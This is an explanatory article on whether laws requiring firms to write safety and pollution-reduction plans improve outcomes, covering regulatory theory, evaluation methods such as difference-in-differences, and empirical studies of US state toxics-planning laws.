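# Do laws that require firms to write safety and environmental plans improve outcomes? The evidence

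## What planning laws require and how their effects are measured

A planning law requires a firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan for reducing them, but does not specify the method it must use or the result it must reach. Governments have passed such laws for chemical plants, food processors, workplaces, ships and pipelines, mostly since the 1980s. Much of the impetus in the United States came from a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, that killed more than 2,000 people. Congress responded in 1990 by ordering federal agencies to make plants that handle dangerous chemicals study what could go wrong and plan against it, and the workplace safety agency issued its rule in 1992. Scholars call regulation through planning laws management-based regulation, the name Coglianese and Lazer gave it in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Lawmakers have recently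 applied planning laws to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The older industries have produced several decades of data on whether these laws reduce harm.

### One factory under three rules

A regulator might want to reduce air pollution from a factory that cleans metal parts in a bath of solvent. Some of the solvent evaporates and leaves through the roof vents.

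A technology rule would require the factory to install and maintain a carbon filter of a stated type on every vent, and an inspector could check by looking at the filters. An emission limit would let the factory choose its equipment but cap its emissions at, say, ten tonnes of solvent a year. An inspector would then need a reliable measurement of what comes out of the vents to check compliance. Both are fixed standards, meaning rules that set either the equipment or method a firm must use or the level of harm it may not exceed.

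A planning law would instead require the factory to work out how much solvent it buys and where in the process it loses some. The factory would then have to list ways of losing less (a lid on the bath, a water-based cleaner, a filter), estimate the cost of each, and write down which it intends to adopt and when. Under some laws, a factory can comply even if it concludes in its plan that no change is worth the money.

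Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and distinguish the three types of rule by the stage at which they apply. Planning laws apply at the planning stage, when managers decide what to do. Technology rules apply at the acting stage, and emission limits at the output stage. They say a required plan usually includes the hazards the firm has identified, the actions it will take against them, procedures for monitoring and correcting problems, employee training, and a way to evaluate and revise the plan.

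Planning laws differ a great deal. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires little more than a "comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. The US federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight topics that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to emergency shutdown. Canadian regulators approve fish processors' safety plans in advance, while American regulators review them during inspections. Massachusetts requires a state-authorised planner to certify each plan, but it keeps the plans confidential and lets firms decide whether to carry them out. Under the federal chemical rules, firms must carry out their plans. Evidence about one planning law may therefore be of little use in judging another.

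A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, later put planning laws into a wider scheme. Interest in rules that make firms set up management systems for their safety risks was the impetus for its report, the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The committee avoided the common labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based", because people often use them inconsistently and so make regulatory choices harder to compare. In the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the chapter that sets out the scheme, the committee sorts rules by whether they command an action (means) or a result (ends), and by whether they aim at one contributor to a harm (micro) or at the harm as a whole (macro). Applied to the solvent factory, the scheme looks like this:

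| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Fit a carbon filter to every vent | Emit no more than ten tonnes of solvent a year |
| **Macro** | Analyse the risks from solvent, write a plan to reduce them, revise it regularly | Do not harm workers or neighbours, and pay if you do |

A planning law belongs in the lower left cell. It requires firms to take certain actions but not to achieve any particular performance. The committee therefore considers it a mistake to call such laws performance-based, as regulators often do because the laws leave firms so much freedom. The distinction affects how to judge whether a law works, because a factory that obeys an emission limit has kept its emissions down, while a factory can obey a planning law without doing so.

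Coglianese sat on the committee, so the agreement between the two schemes does not independently confirm either one. He and a co-author mention his membership in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, an essay in The Regulatory Review named after the report.

Disclosure laws are a borderline case. Coglianese and Lazer count one as an elementary planning law if its purpose is to make managers notice and address what their firm is doing. In 1986 Congress required plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is the public database of those reports. Researchers use the TRI to measure the effects of pollution-planning laws, but the TRI may itself have reduced pollution in every state, including those without a planning law. According to Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, some managers were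 shocked to find their company near the top of the list of polluters and began setting targets and monitoring releases.

### From plan to outcome

A planning law is meant to reduce harm in steps. The firm analyses its risks, writes a plan based on that analysis, and carries out the plan, which then reduces harm. Any of these steps can fail. The solvent factory may overlook its largest leak, or find the leak and leave it out of the plan because the repair is expensive. It may promise the repair and never make it, which is called paper compliance, meaning that a firm has the required documents without the practices they describe. Or it may carry out the plan by switching to a different solvent that turns out to be just as harmful.

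Coglianese and Lazer model a firm as making two decisions. When it decides whether to plan, it knows the cost of planning, *C*, but only the expected gain or loss from carrying out the plan, *E(M)*. When it decides whether to carry out the plan, it knows the actual gain or loss, *M*. Without a law, the firm plans only if *E(M)* is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan only if *M* is greater than zero.

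If a firm expects planning to be a waste of money when planning would actually reveal savings, a penalty for failing to plan is enough, because once the firm has found the savings it will pursue them out of self-interest. The Massachusetts law rests on this theory. If the plan would instead benefit the public at the firm's expense, so that *M* is negative, the firm will carry it out only if the expected penalty for not doing so is larger than the loss. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case firms are reluctant both to plan and to follow through, so the regulator has to enforce both steps.

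Enforcing only the implementation of plans, and not the planning itself, can backfire. In their example, a firm thinks a study has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million. The study's expected value is $100,000, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. If the regulator then forces firms to carry out whatever their studies find, and there is also a 10% chance of finding a measure that helps the public but costs the firm $2 million, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not do it. A firm that has already done the study has a reason to hide what it found.

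Measuring how well firms make and keep plans is therefore different from measuring harm, and the two can give very different results, as they did in American food safety. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points at which food could become contaminated and to control them. When it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. Yet its tests found Salmonella roughly 10 to 60 per cent less often than before the rule, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer report both sets of figures. The defective plans may still have done some good, or contamination may have been falling for other reasons. The department had also set fixed limits on Salmonella alongside the planning requirement, and those may have caused the decline.

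The National Academies committee observed that regulators tend to combine management-system rules with narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk. An evaluation based only on outcomes may therefore measure their combined effect.

### Four families of law

Researchers have built up a body of quantitative evidence on four types of planning law, which differ in what they require and in what researchers can measure.

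Pollution-planning laws require plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan for source reduction, which means using or generating less of a substance instead of treating it afterwards. Coglianese and Nash counted 14 US states with laws similar to the Massachusetts act.

Workplace safety program rules require employers to keep a written program for finding hazards, correcting them and training workers. Since 1991, California has required nearly every employer to have one.

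The International Safety Management Code requires companies that operate merchant ships to run a safety management system, made up of written procedures, duties, training and audits. The United Nations shipping agency made the code compulsory in stages from 1998. The country whose flag a ship flies, or a private body acting for it, audits the company and the ship and issues the certificates the ship needs to trade internationally.

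US regulators introduced integrity management rules for pipelines in the early 2000s. The rules require operators to have a written program for identifying the stretches of pipe where a failure would do the most damage, assessing their condition and repairing defects. They also set deadlines for some inspections and repairs, so they are partly fixed standards.

### Separating the law's effect from everything else

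Comparing harm before and after a planning law cannot show how much of the change would have happened anyway. Massachusetts made this comparison for its toxics law. Between 1990 and 1999, firms in the state cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41 per cent and their toxic emissions by 87 per cent, and the state attributed at least part of the decline to the law. Emissions fell by more than the national average. But Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states also beat the national average without comparable laws, so something else was reducing emissions in the region.

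Measuring a law's effect requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the law. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. Ideally, as Bennear and Coglianese (2004) put it in *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, evaluators would travel back in time, replay the same years without the law and subtract. The best substitute is to assign the law at random, so that firms under it differ from the others only by chance. Environmental policy almost never works that way, so researchers use existing firms outside the law as a comparison. A study's credibility depends mostly on how well those firms show what would have happened without the law.

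The main threat is selection, meaning that the states or firms under a law may have differed from the others before it applied. Bennear and Coglianese give the example of an imaginary law that covers electronics plants in Massachusetts but not in Connecticut. If the Massachusetts plants are larger, a plain comparison mixes the effect of the law with the effect of size. When size is the only difference that matters, researchers can use regression to estimate the law's effect while holding size constant, or they can match each Massachusetts plant with a Connecticut plant of the same size. When many characteristics matter, exact matches become scarce. Researchers then often use these characteristics to estimate each plant's probability of coming under the law, and match plants with similar probabilities.

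Such corrections can change the result. Under the Clean Air Act, counties with too much sulphur dioxide faced stricter rules than other counties, and their sulphur dioxide levels later fell faster. The economist Michael Greenstone, whose study Bennear and Coglianese describe, controlled for income, employment and population, and also matched counties on their probability of facing the stricter rules. The remaining effect was small and generally not statistically significant.

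Regression and matching can adjust only for recorded differences, and databases seldom record a manager's commitment to the environment. Coglianese and Nash give the example of Louisiana Pacific, a wood products company that adopted an environmental management system after the federal government sued it over unlawful air releases. One of its plants then found a way to recycle wood chips. The system may have led to the recycling, or the lawsuit may have led to both the system and the recycling.

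Research on voluntary certification is a poor guide to planning laws because the firms that sign up may be the ones that were going to improve anyway. Under a planning law, firms can't opt out, but states still choose whether to pass one. The Massachusetts law followed a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination, and a campaign by an environmental group strong enough that industry negotiated the law to avoid outright bans on chemicals. Plants in a state with that much public anger may well have cut their releases without any planning requirement.

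Regression to the mean can also make a law passed after an unusually bad year look more effective than it is, because such a year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one without any intervention. Suppose the plants in a state release about 80 units of a chemical in a normal year, a run of spills raises the total to 100, and the legislature then passes a planning law. The next year's total will probably be close to 80 even if the plans have no effect. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the drop of about 20 units to the law. Averaging several years before the law gives a fairer baseline.

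### Difference-in-differences

Many of the stronger studies of planning laws use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change over the same period in an unregulated one. Suppose researchers have these average releases per plant:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated plants | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Unregulated plants | 100 | 85 | −15 |

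The estimated effect is (70 − 100) − (85 − 100) = −15 units. A before-and-after comparison of the regulated plants alone would have given −30. Based on the change at the unregulated plants, the regulated plants would have fallen to 85 even without the law.

The two groups need not start at the same level, because the method compares only changes. Any constant difference between them cancels out, including unmeasured ones such as a gap in managerial commitment. The researcher must assume, however, that outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers cannot test this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in the years before the law. A study that shows this for five or ten years deserves more trust than one with a single earlier year of data. Even then, something else that happens in the regulated state at the same time, such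 as a new emission limit or the closure of a large plant, can still distort the estimate. The method also does not correct for regression to the mean. If a law follows an unusually bad year, outcomes in the regulated state would probably improve anyway, while neighboring plants that had no such year would not show a similar improvement.

The estimated effect also depends on whether changes are measured in units or percentages. Suppose the unregulated plants had started at 200 units and fallen to 170. Both groups would have improved by 30 units, so the law would appear to have had no effect. In percentage terms, however, the regulated plants would have improved by 30 per cent and the others by 15, so the law would look useful. The researcher has to decide whether, without the law, the two groups would more plausibly have changed by the same amount or by the same percentage. Studies of the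 same law can disagree for this reason alone.

A real effect can also look smaller in the data or not show up at all. A company with plants in several states may use ideas from its Massachusetts plan at its unregulated plants elsewhere, so the comparison group improves too. Firms that expect a law may make changes before it takes effect, which lowers the starting point. The estimate is also an average over every plant under the law, including those that filed a plan but did not act on it. If only half the regulated plants in the example changed anything, the 15-unit average would mean a cut of about 30 units at the plants that did. Rare disasters may provide too few events for any comparison to detect a change.

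A plant that makes fewer products usually releases less pollution, so careful studies adjust for changes in output. Most pollution studies measure releases instead of illness because it is hard to trace illness to a particular plant. Planning can also affect how much harm is reported. A factory that measures its solvent losses for the first time may report more of them, and workers who have just had safety training may report injuries that they used to ignore. A law that reduced harm could therefore appear in the statistics to have increased it.

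## Four views of what planning laws achieve

People who study planning laws, enforce them or work under them disagree about what the laws achieve. Some believe firms know their own plants best and find savings when they are required to look for them. Others believe firms write the plans but change little. Many credit the measures that accompany the plan, such as inspections, fines, technical advice and publicity, and some think the evidence cannot yet settle the matter. Writers often hold several of these views at once. Coglianese and Lazer, for example, set out the theory behind planning laws and also gave some of the strongest reasons to doubt them.

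### Firms know their own plants best

One argument for planning laws is that firms know more about their own plants than regulators do. An inspector who visits the solvent factory once a year can see the bath and the vents, but the workers know that somebody leaves the lid off over lunch. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a planning law leaves decisions to "those who possess the most information about risks and potential control methods", so a firm may choose cheaper and more effective measures than a regulator would. They add that managers are more likely to consider a rule reasonable, and therefore obey it, if their own firm wrote it. Conditions in a plant also change abruptly, and its managers can adapt sooner than an agency can rewrite a regulation.

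Knowing about a hazard does not give a firm a reason to fix it, and Coglianese and Lazer accept this. They claim only that planning laws suit certain problems. In their analysis, the regulator's choice depends on how cheaply it can measure the harm and on how much the regulated firms resemble one another, both across plants and over time. If measurement is cheap, the regulator can cap the harm. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can find one good method and require it everywhere. The case for a planning law is strongest where neither is possible:

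| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | A limit on harm or a required method | A limit on harm |
| **Harm costly to measure** | A required method | A planning law |

Food processing belongs in the bottom right cell. Laboratory tests for bacteria take time, and processors sometimes have to ship perishable products before the results arrive. When the US Food and Drug Administration wrote its planning rule for fruit juice, a narrow industry, it said that no two processors shared the same source of materials, technique or building. Chemical accidents also belong there, because no laboratory test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely and the federal workplace rule covers more than 25,000 sites. Coglianese and Lazer include toxic pollution too, but it fits less well because plants already report their releases to the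 TRI every year.

Even under these conditions, Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits "just potential", because the regulator still has to get firms to aim their plans at the public's goals and then carry out those plans. They consider only whether a planning law reduces harm, not whether the reduction is worth the cost.

### Why a profit-seeking firm would need a law

A profit-seeking firm might need a law to make it plan even if planning saves money. The usual explanation is that looking for savings also costs money.

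Suppose a study of solvent use would cost the factory $20,000 and have a 10 per cent chance of finding a project worth $150,000 to the owner. The expected gain is 0.10 × $150,000 = $15,000, which is $5,000 less than the cost, so a sensible owner does not commission the study. If the owners of 100 such factories all make the same sensible decision, about ten profitable projects go undiscovered.

Now suppose that a law makes all 100 factories do the study. They spend $2 million and find ten projects worth $1.5 million in total. The regulator does not have to force factories to carry out the projects, because each one is profitable. But the factories as a group lose $500,000, or $50,000 for each project found. The law is worth having only if the projects also prevent, on average, more than $50,000 of harm each to workers and neighbours.

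More generally, let *C* again be the cost of planning, *p* the chance that the study reveals a project, *V* the project's value to the firm and *H* the harm it avoids for everyone else. Without a law, the firm does the study only if its expected gain, *pV*, exceeds *C*. Society gains from the study if *p*(*V* + *H*) exceeds *C*, which means that *H* must exceed *C*/*p* − *V*. In the example, that is $200,000 − $150,000 = $50,000. If *p* were 5 per cent, *H* would have to exceed $250,000. If *p* were above about 13 per cent, firms would do the study anyway and the law would add nothing. Legislatures seldom know *p* before they pass the law.

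The example also shows why success stories are a poor guide to whether planning pays off. A factory that found a project can truthfully report that planning earned it a net $130,000, but the ninety others that lost $20,000 each are unlikely to publicize their losses.

This argument assumes that firms judge the odds correctly. Coglianese and Lazer raise the possibility, based on research into how managers make decisions, that managers often settle for good enough results and attend to only a few concerns at a time. Suppose the true chance of finding a project is 30 per cent and nobody at the factories had thought about solvent. The compulsory studies then reveal 30 projects worth $4.5 million at a cost of $2 million, so the factories gain even without counting the harm avoided. Whether planning laws save firms money on average therefore depends on how good firms already are at noticing savings.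 If firms estimate the odds accurately, the extra studies a law requires must cost them more than they return.

A firm also has no reason to count what its discovery would be worth to others. At a Harvard conference summarised in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash, 2005), Andrew King pointed out that businesses want to keep information about their operations from competitors. A regulator that reads the plans can pass ideas on to other firms. If each of the ten projects in the original example also worked at one other factory, at no further cost, the studies would yield $3 million at a cost of $2 million. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that regulators can act as a "quasi-consultant" in this way, provided they get involved while firms are still planning.

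### Firms write documents and change little

Firms' superior knowledge can also weaken planning laws. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the hazards only a firm can see are also the ones it can most safely leave out of its plan. If the solvent factory has a cracked pipe under the floor that is expensive to repair and that an inspector is unlikely to find, the manager gains little by writing it down. Coglianese and Lazer expect some firms to spend as little as possible on analysis and to write plans that minimise their own costs. Inspectors can check that a plan exists much more easily than they can judge its quality.

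Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, make a version of this argument that does not assume firms are calculating. They interviewed managers and workers at two Australian mining companies whose head offices were trying to run safety through management systems. They argue that a rule on the height of a guardrail is easy to police, but people can legitimately interpret a safety management system in several ways, so much depends on whether the people at the site, who seldom wrote it, believe in it. Workers who distrusted management went through the motions without expecting anything to come of it, which sociologists call ritualism. At one mine, workers had to complete a written safety analysis before each job, and they readily admitted that it was common to fill in a week's worth at home.

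Plans could become a ritual even when head office was sincere about them. Mine supervisors often felt torn between management and the crews they had come from, and middle managers saw the paperwork as a way for their superiors to watch them or shift the blame. According to Gunningham and Sinclair, more auditing and surveillance can make matters worse by signalling distrust and encouraging more ritual. The mines with the best safety records gave workers and site managers more say.

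One participant at the Harvard conference thought that a management system is merely a by-product of managers' existing commitment to improve. A legislature can require the system but not the commitment. Coglianese and Nash conclude that if commitment produces most of the improvement, requiring management actions will probably not bring the gains expected. Many participants also thought that the largest environmental gains need heavy capital investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that a planning exercise alone would lead a firm to either.

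Gunningham and Sinclair studied only two companies in an industry with a bitter labour history, and much of what they saw was head office regulating its own mines rather than a government regulating a company. They also reject the most pessimistic reading of their evidence, because managers at the best mines had deliberately built trust. They argue that plans fail where trust is missing, and that a law can do little to create it.

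### Enforcement, help and publicity do the work

Coglianese and Lazer say that a planning law will succeed only if the government can make non-compliance expensive enough, either by catching more offenders or by punishing them harder. Suppose the solvent factory's plan includes a repair that would cost it $40,000 more than it saves, and the fine for not doing the repair is $200,000. If the factory has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $20,000 and the manager will ignore the plan. If that chance rises to 25 per cent, the expected fine is $50,000 and the manager will order the repair.

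Enforcing a plan takes different skills from enforcing a fixed standard. American meat inspectors were in every plant continuously, but they were trained to inspect carcasses by sight and smell. Coglianese and Lazer report that the inspectors could check whether a plant was following its plan, but not whether the plan was sound. Some governments let firms hire private auditors instead. This saves public money but gives auditors a reason to please the firms that hire them, so the regulator has to monitor both.

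Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, conclude from a study of American plants subject to the Clean Air Act that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Firms were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Activists can also watch firms, and Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, quotes Short as calling them "another source of surveillance". The study is only indirect evidence about planning laws, because its firms had volunteered their commitments. If the finding about threats also applies to planning laws, it counts against them, since they obtain every commitment under threat. Short and Toffel also found that firms with poor records were the least likely to follow through, and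 those are presumably the firms that legislators most want to reach.

Speir (2007), in a review of *Leveraging the Private Sector*, the book that grew out of the Harvard conference, concludes that "economics and traditional regulation" matter most for the main kinds of air and water pollution. He cites Robert Kagan's research on pulp mills, where cost pressures seemed to stop even the most committed managers from getting far ahead of their competitors in controlling pollution. Unlike a plan written at one mill, a fixed standard removes that obstacle because it binds every mill. Speir thinks planning does work on things that staff at the site control directly, such as leaks, spills and energy use. By this reasoning, a planning law might get the lid put back on the bath at the solvent factory, but replacing the production line would take a fixed standard.

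Coglianese and Nash describe two ways in which the information from planning can change behaviour. It can show managers a problem they had missed or, if published, lead neighbours and customers to put pressure on them. The Massachusetts plans are confidential, so they can work only in the first way. Technical help matters most for small firms, many of which lack the staff to do a useful study even when they want to comply.

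These effects may be hard to separate from those of the plan itself. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency set out to make the lower Charles River in Boston fit for fishing and swimming by 2005. The economists Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson argued that threatened and actual enforcement of existing rules played a significant role in the clean-up. But, as Speir recounts, they also found that the goal had motivated the agency's staff to enforce those rules. A planning law could similarly strengthen enforcement if inspectors learn from a plant's plan where to look. Several participants at the conference thought that management-based approaches work best, or only work, when firms fear tougher rules if they do badly. American planning laws have always operated alongside extensive conventional regulation, so nobody has observed how they perform without it.

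### The evidence cannot yet tell

In 2003 Coglianese and Lazer called their own before-and-after figures a limited estimate at best. In 2006 Coglianese and Nash wrote that research "has tended to lag behind" the use of these approaches. In 2009 Gunningham and Sinclair found so few studies of compulsory planning that they also had to draw on voluntary programs. Researchers have since published a good deal more, but studies of pollution-planning laws conflict. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) is among those that found a benefit.

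Coglianese and Lazer's conditions create a more lasting problem than the shortage of studies. Planning laws make most sense where harm is hard to measure and firms differ from one another, but evaluators need a measure of harm and a group of similar firms for comparison. It is therefore hardest to show that planning laws work where the case for them is strongest. Pollution is a partial exception because the TRI provides a measure. The field with some of the best data thus fits the conditions least well, so it is risky to generalise from pollution to accidents.

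Participants at the Harvard conference also raised practical difficulties. A plan may lead to many small improvements across a plant, and a researcher who tracks only one of them could miss their combined effect. Effects may also be slow, because a study's findings have to reach the engineers who design products and processes, who may not use them until the next production line. Interviews cannot supply the missing data on managers' commitment, because few managers will tell an interviewer that they do not care about the environment. Speir points out that one large survey of facilities recorded only whether managers thought their performance had improved.

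These points are sound, but together they could excuse almost any disappointing result, because a defender can always reply that the benefits were too scattered, too slow or in something nobody measured. The argument is more persuasive when its defenders say in advance how large an effect they expect and how soon it should appear. Some conclusions are still possible despite the uncertainty. Coglianese and Nash thought that management-based approaches deserved more use, but judged their results "unlikely to be significant or reliable enough" to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

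### Where the views part

If firms find savings once they look, harm should fall more at regulated firms than at comparable unregulated ones, even where enforcement is light. If they merely write documents, harm should fall about equally at both. Those who credit enforcement expect improvement mainly where inspectors visit, fines are real or outsiders are watching. The size of any improvement also matters, since in the example of the 100 factories a law could produce ten real projects and still not be worth having.

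An improvement among regulated firms does not show whether the plan or its enforcement caused it. To separate the two, researchers need to compare cases where only one varies, such as the same planning duty under strict and lax inspectors. Laws like the one in Massachusetts help because they do not require firms to carry out their plans. Any improvement these laws cause cannot come from fear of a fine for ignoring the plan, but it could come from technical help or worry about stricter future rules.

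The four views differ most on rare harms. Supporters of planning laws think they suit chemical accidents well, because such accidents often result from interactions inside an organisation that a fixed standard would miss. Sceptics can reply that a worthless plan may last longest where accidents are rare, because years can pass before anything exposes it. Those who credit enforcement would rely on inspections, because a fine that applies only after a rare accident will seldom be paid. Those who doubt the evidence would add that a handful of accidents is too few to show which view is right.

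People also disagree about whether firms carry out their plans. Those who expect planning to reveal savings would predict that firms carry out the measures that save money and drop many of the rest unless the regulator insists. Those who expect firms to comply only on paper would predict complete files and little change on the factory floor. Counting the plans that firms carry out cannot settle this, because a firm that wants a clean record can plan only what it already meant to do.

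## Did state pollution-planning laws reduce toxic releases?

Plants have had to report their toxic releases to the TRI since 1987 and their new source-reduction projects since 1991. Researchers can therefore check whether planning laws affect both the number of projects and the pounds of toxic chemicals released, as they are supposed to. Two studies look specifically at planning duties. Both find that the duties led to more projects, but they disagree about the effect on pounds released.

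### Two studies of planning duties

Bennear tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, comparing those in the 14 states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s with those in other states. Plants under a planning law cut their releases by more pounds and were more likely to carry out source reduction. She also compared the number of listed chemicals each plant reported, but in her abstract she mentions no similar improvement on that measure.

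The size of the effect is less clear. In her abstract, Bennear does not say how large the effect was or how long it lasted. Coglianese and Nash, summarising the version she presented at the Harvard conference, write that regulated plants cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable unregulated plants, but they do not say over what period.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed 6,486 plants that released an average of about 197,000 pounds each per year. If the 60,000-pound reduction is an annual figure and Bennear's plants were of similar size, planning cut their releases by about 30 per cent. Her plants were probably smaller, though, because Bui and Kapon kept only plants that reported every year for 16 years.

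A few plants can also account for most of an average cut measured in pounds. In Bui and Kapon's data the standard deviation of releases, which measures how widely plants differ, is more than six times the mean, so a few very large polluters account for much of the total. Suppose one plant out of 100 cuts its releases from 10 million pounds to 4 million and the other 99 change nothing. The average cut is 60,000 pounds, but the average percentage cut is 0.6 per cent. Only the percentage reflects how little the law changed at a typical plant.

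Bennear's estimate of the laws' effect would also include any clean-up caused by public anger that grew in the planning states just as they passed the laws.

Ramirez Harrington (2013), in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, studied plants owned by large American firms in the S&P 500 from 1991 to 2001. She used dynamic panel models, which explain a plant's result in one year partly by its result the year before. This helps separate the effect of a law from a plant's existing habits. Unlike Bennear, she compared several requirements found in state toxics laws: reporting, mandatory planning and numerical goals for cutting waste.

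In Ramirez Harrington's data, state toxic waste laws reduced releases and encouraged prevention overall, but individual requirements had different effects. Plants in states with mandatory planning adopted more prevention practices. She concludes that planning and reporting requirements may promote practices that improve a firm's public image and draw on technical know-how, but "are not causing meaningful pollution reductions". Numerical goals cut releases, but only at plants that had faced a lot of enforcement.

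She also found that mandatory planning had a stronger effect on plants with previous experience of pollution prevention. This suggests that a plant needs some expertise before a planning requirement has much effect. If compulsory studies worked by making managers look for savings they had never considered, plants without that experience should have responded most. Large listed companies are more likely to have the expertise, so the requirement might do even less at small firms. But large companies may have already found their most profitable projects, in which case her sample would understate the effect of planning elsewhere.

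### From more projects to fewer pounds

The disagreement between Bennear and Ramirez Harrington depends partly on how much pollution a typical project prevents. Ranson, Cox and colleagues estimated this in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases* (2015), using data on 334,000 source-reduction projects at 21,550 plants. They did not study planning laws, and their difference-in-differences analysis compared chemicals rather than states.

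When a plant started a project aimed at one chemical, researchers compared the change in that chemical's releases with the change in releases of the plant's other chemicals. This removes the effect of a fall in production, which should lower releases of all of them. They also separately compared the chemical's releases with those of the same chemical at other plants in the same industry, which removes the effect of a new rule or technology that changed the whole industry's use of it.

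Releases of the chemical that a project targeted fell by 16 per cent compared with the plant's other chemicals, and by 9 per cent compared with the same chemical at other plants. Releases in these groups had followed similar trends in the five years before the projects, so the comparisons look fair. The drop came in the year of the project and lasted at least five years. Earlier work that Ramirez Harrington co-wrote had suggested that such gains fade within five years.

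Ranson and colleagues think that chemical substitution may explain the gap between 16 and 9 per cent. Suppose the solvent factory replaces some of solvent A with solvent B, so that releases of A fall by 10 per cent and releases of B rise by 6 per cent. Comparing A with B within the plant gives a cut of 16 per cent, because it assumes that releases of A would also have risen by 6 per cent without the law. Comparing A at this plant with A at other plants gives 10 per cent. Neither figure is reduced to account for the extra B.

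The size of the reduction depended on the kind of project. Changes to raw materials cut releases by 20 per cent relative to the plant's other chemicals, changes to cleaning and degreasing by 15 per cent, and changes to the product by 13 per cent. Better operating practices, such as improved maintenance schedules and record keeping, cut them by about 5 per cent. Inventory control, such as better labelling, had no detectable effect. Ranson and colleagues conclude that costlier projects cut releases more.

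Their figures give a rough estimate of how much a planning law could reduce releases. On average, plants in their sample reported a project for each chemical in about one year out of four, or about 1.3 projects per chemical over five years. If a planning law raised the number of projects by 10 per cent, it would add 0.13 projects per chemical over that period. Each project cuts releases by 9 to 16 per cent, so releases after five years would be only 1 or 2 per cent lower. To cut releases by 10 per cent, the law would have to raise the number of projects by 50 to 90 per cent.

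This assumes that the extra projects work as well as the average one. They may not, because plants presumably start with the most promising projects, and a manager who needs something to put in a plan can easily choose a new labelling procedure. The increase in source reduction projects that both studies of planning duties found is therefore a poor guide to the effect on pollution. Ramirez Harrington found more prevention but little change in releases, as one would expect if the law mostly produced cheap projects. A cut of 1 or 2 per cent would also be hard to detect in data this variable.

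Ranson and colleagues also estimate that source reduction prevented 4.8 to 14.4 billion pounds of releases between 1991 and 2012, or 9 to 24 per cent of what plants would otherwise have released. The estimate covers every source reduction project in the country, including the many that plants would have done without a planning law. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which promotes source reduction, paid for the study, and one of the four authors worked in the agency's TRI program.

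### Free advice, grants and fees

By May 1991, 48 states had adopted some kind of pollution-prevention program, according to Bui and Kapon. Bennear counts only 14 states that adopted planning laws, so most of these programs must have relied on other measures.

Bui and Kapon collected data on six types of state program: technical help such as hotlines and site visits, educational seminars, grants, awards, fees for filing TRI reports, and penalties for failing to file. None of these requires a plant to write a plan. Their estimate of the effect of having a state program is therefore closer to the effect of offering help, with some pressure to report, and does not show what a planning requirement achieves.

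They followed their 6,486 plants from 1988 to 2003 and compared each plant with itself before and after its state adopted a program, controlling for changes that affected all plants in a given year. Their main finding is that state programs cut releases by 11 to 15 per cent. They also split the plants by whether their state adopted a program before or after 1990, the year of a federal pollution-prevention law. The table shows the estimates from their November 2011 draft, which preceded the 2012 journal article, converted from logarithms to percentages. The bracketed ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the draft's standard errors.

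| | All plants | States that adopted before 1990 | States that adopted after 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All chemicals** | −10% (−17 to −3) | −24% (−33 to −15) | −9% (−35 to +28) |
| **Chemicals outside the Clean Air Act** | −16% (−24 to −8) | −21% (−32 to −7) | −9% (−37 to +31) |

Bui and Kapon find no statistically significant direct effect in the late-adopting states, but their estimate is too imprecise to show that the programs there failed. The estimate of −9 per cent is close to the −10 per cent for all plants, but the data are compatible with anything from a cut of about a third to an increase of more than a quarter. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Bui and Kapon adjusted their standard errors for clustering, the tendency of results within a group to move together, but do not say which group they used. If they clustered by plant, they treated thousands of plants as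 separate tests of about 50 state decisions.

Results also varied by type of program. Technical help cut releases of chemicals outside the Clean Air Act by about 20 per cent. Grants were associated with higher releases at first, and their net effect took about four years to reach zero. Eleven states set goals for cutting toxic releases or hazardous waste by 30 to 80 per cent, with no penalties for missing them. Releases of all chemicals in those states rose after adoption. Bui and Kapon find this hard to explain and attribute it to the small number of states and to overlap with the Clean Air Act. The increase disappeared when they left out chemicals covered by that act. They found a large cut in the three states that had adopted goals early, too few to support much of a conclusion. The lack of an overall reduction fits Ramirez Harrington's finding that goals work only alongside heavy enforcement.

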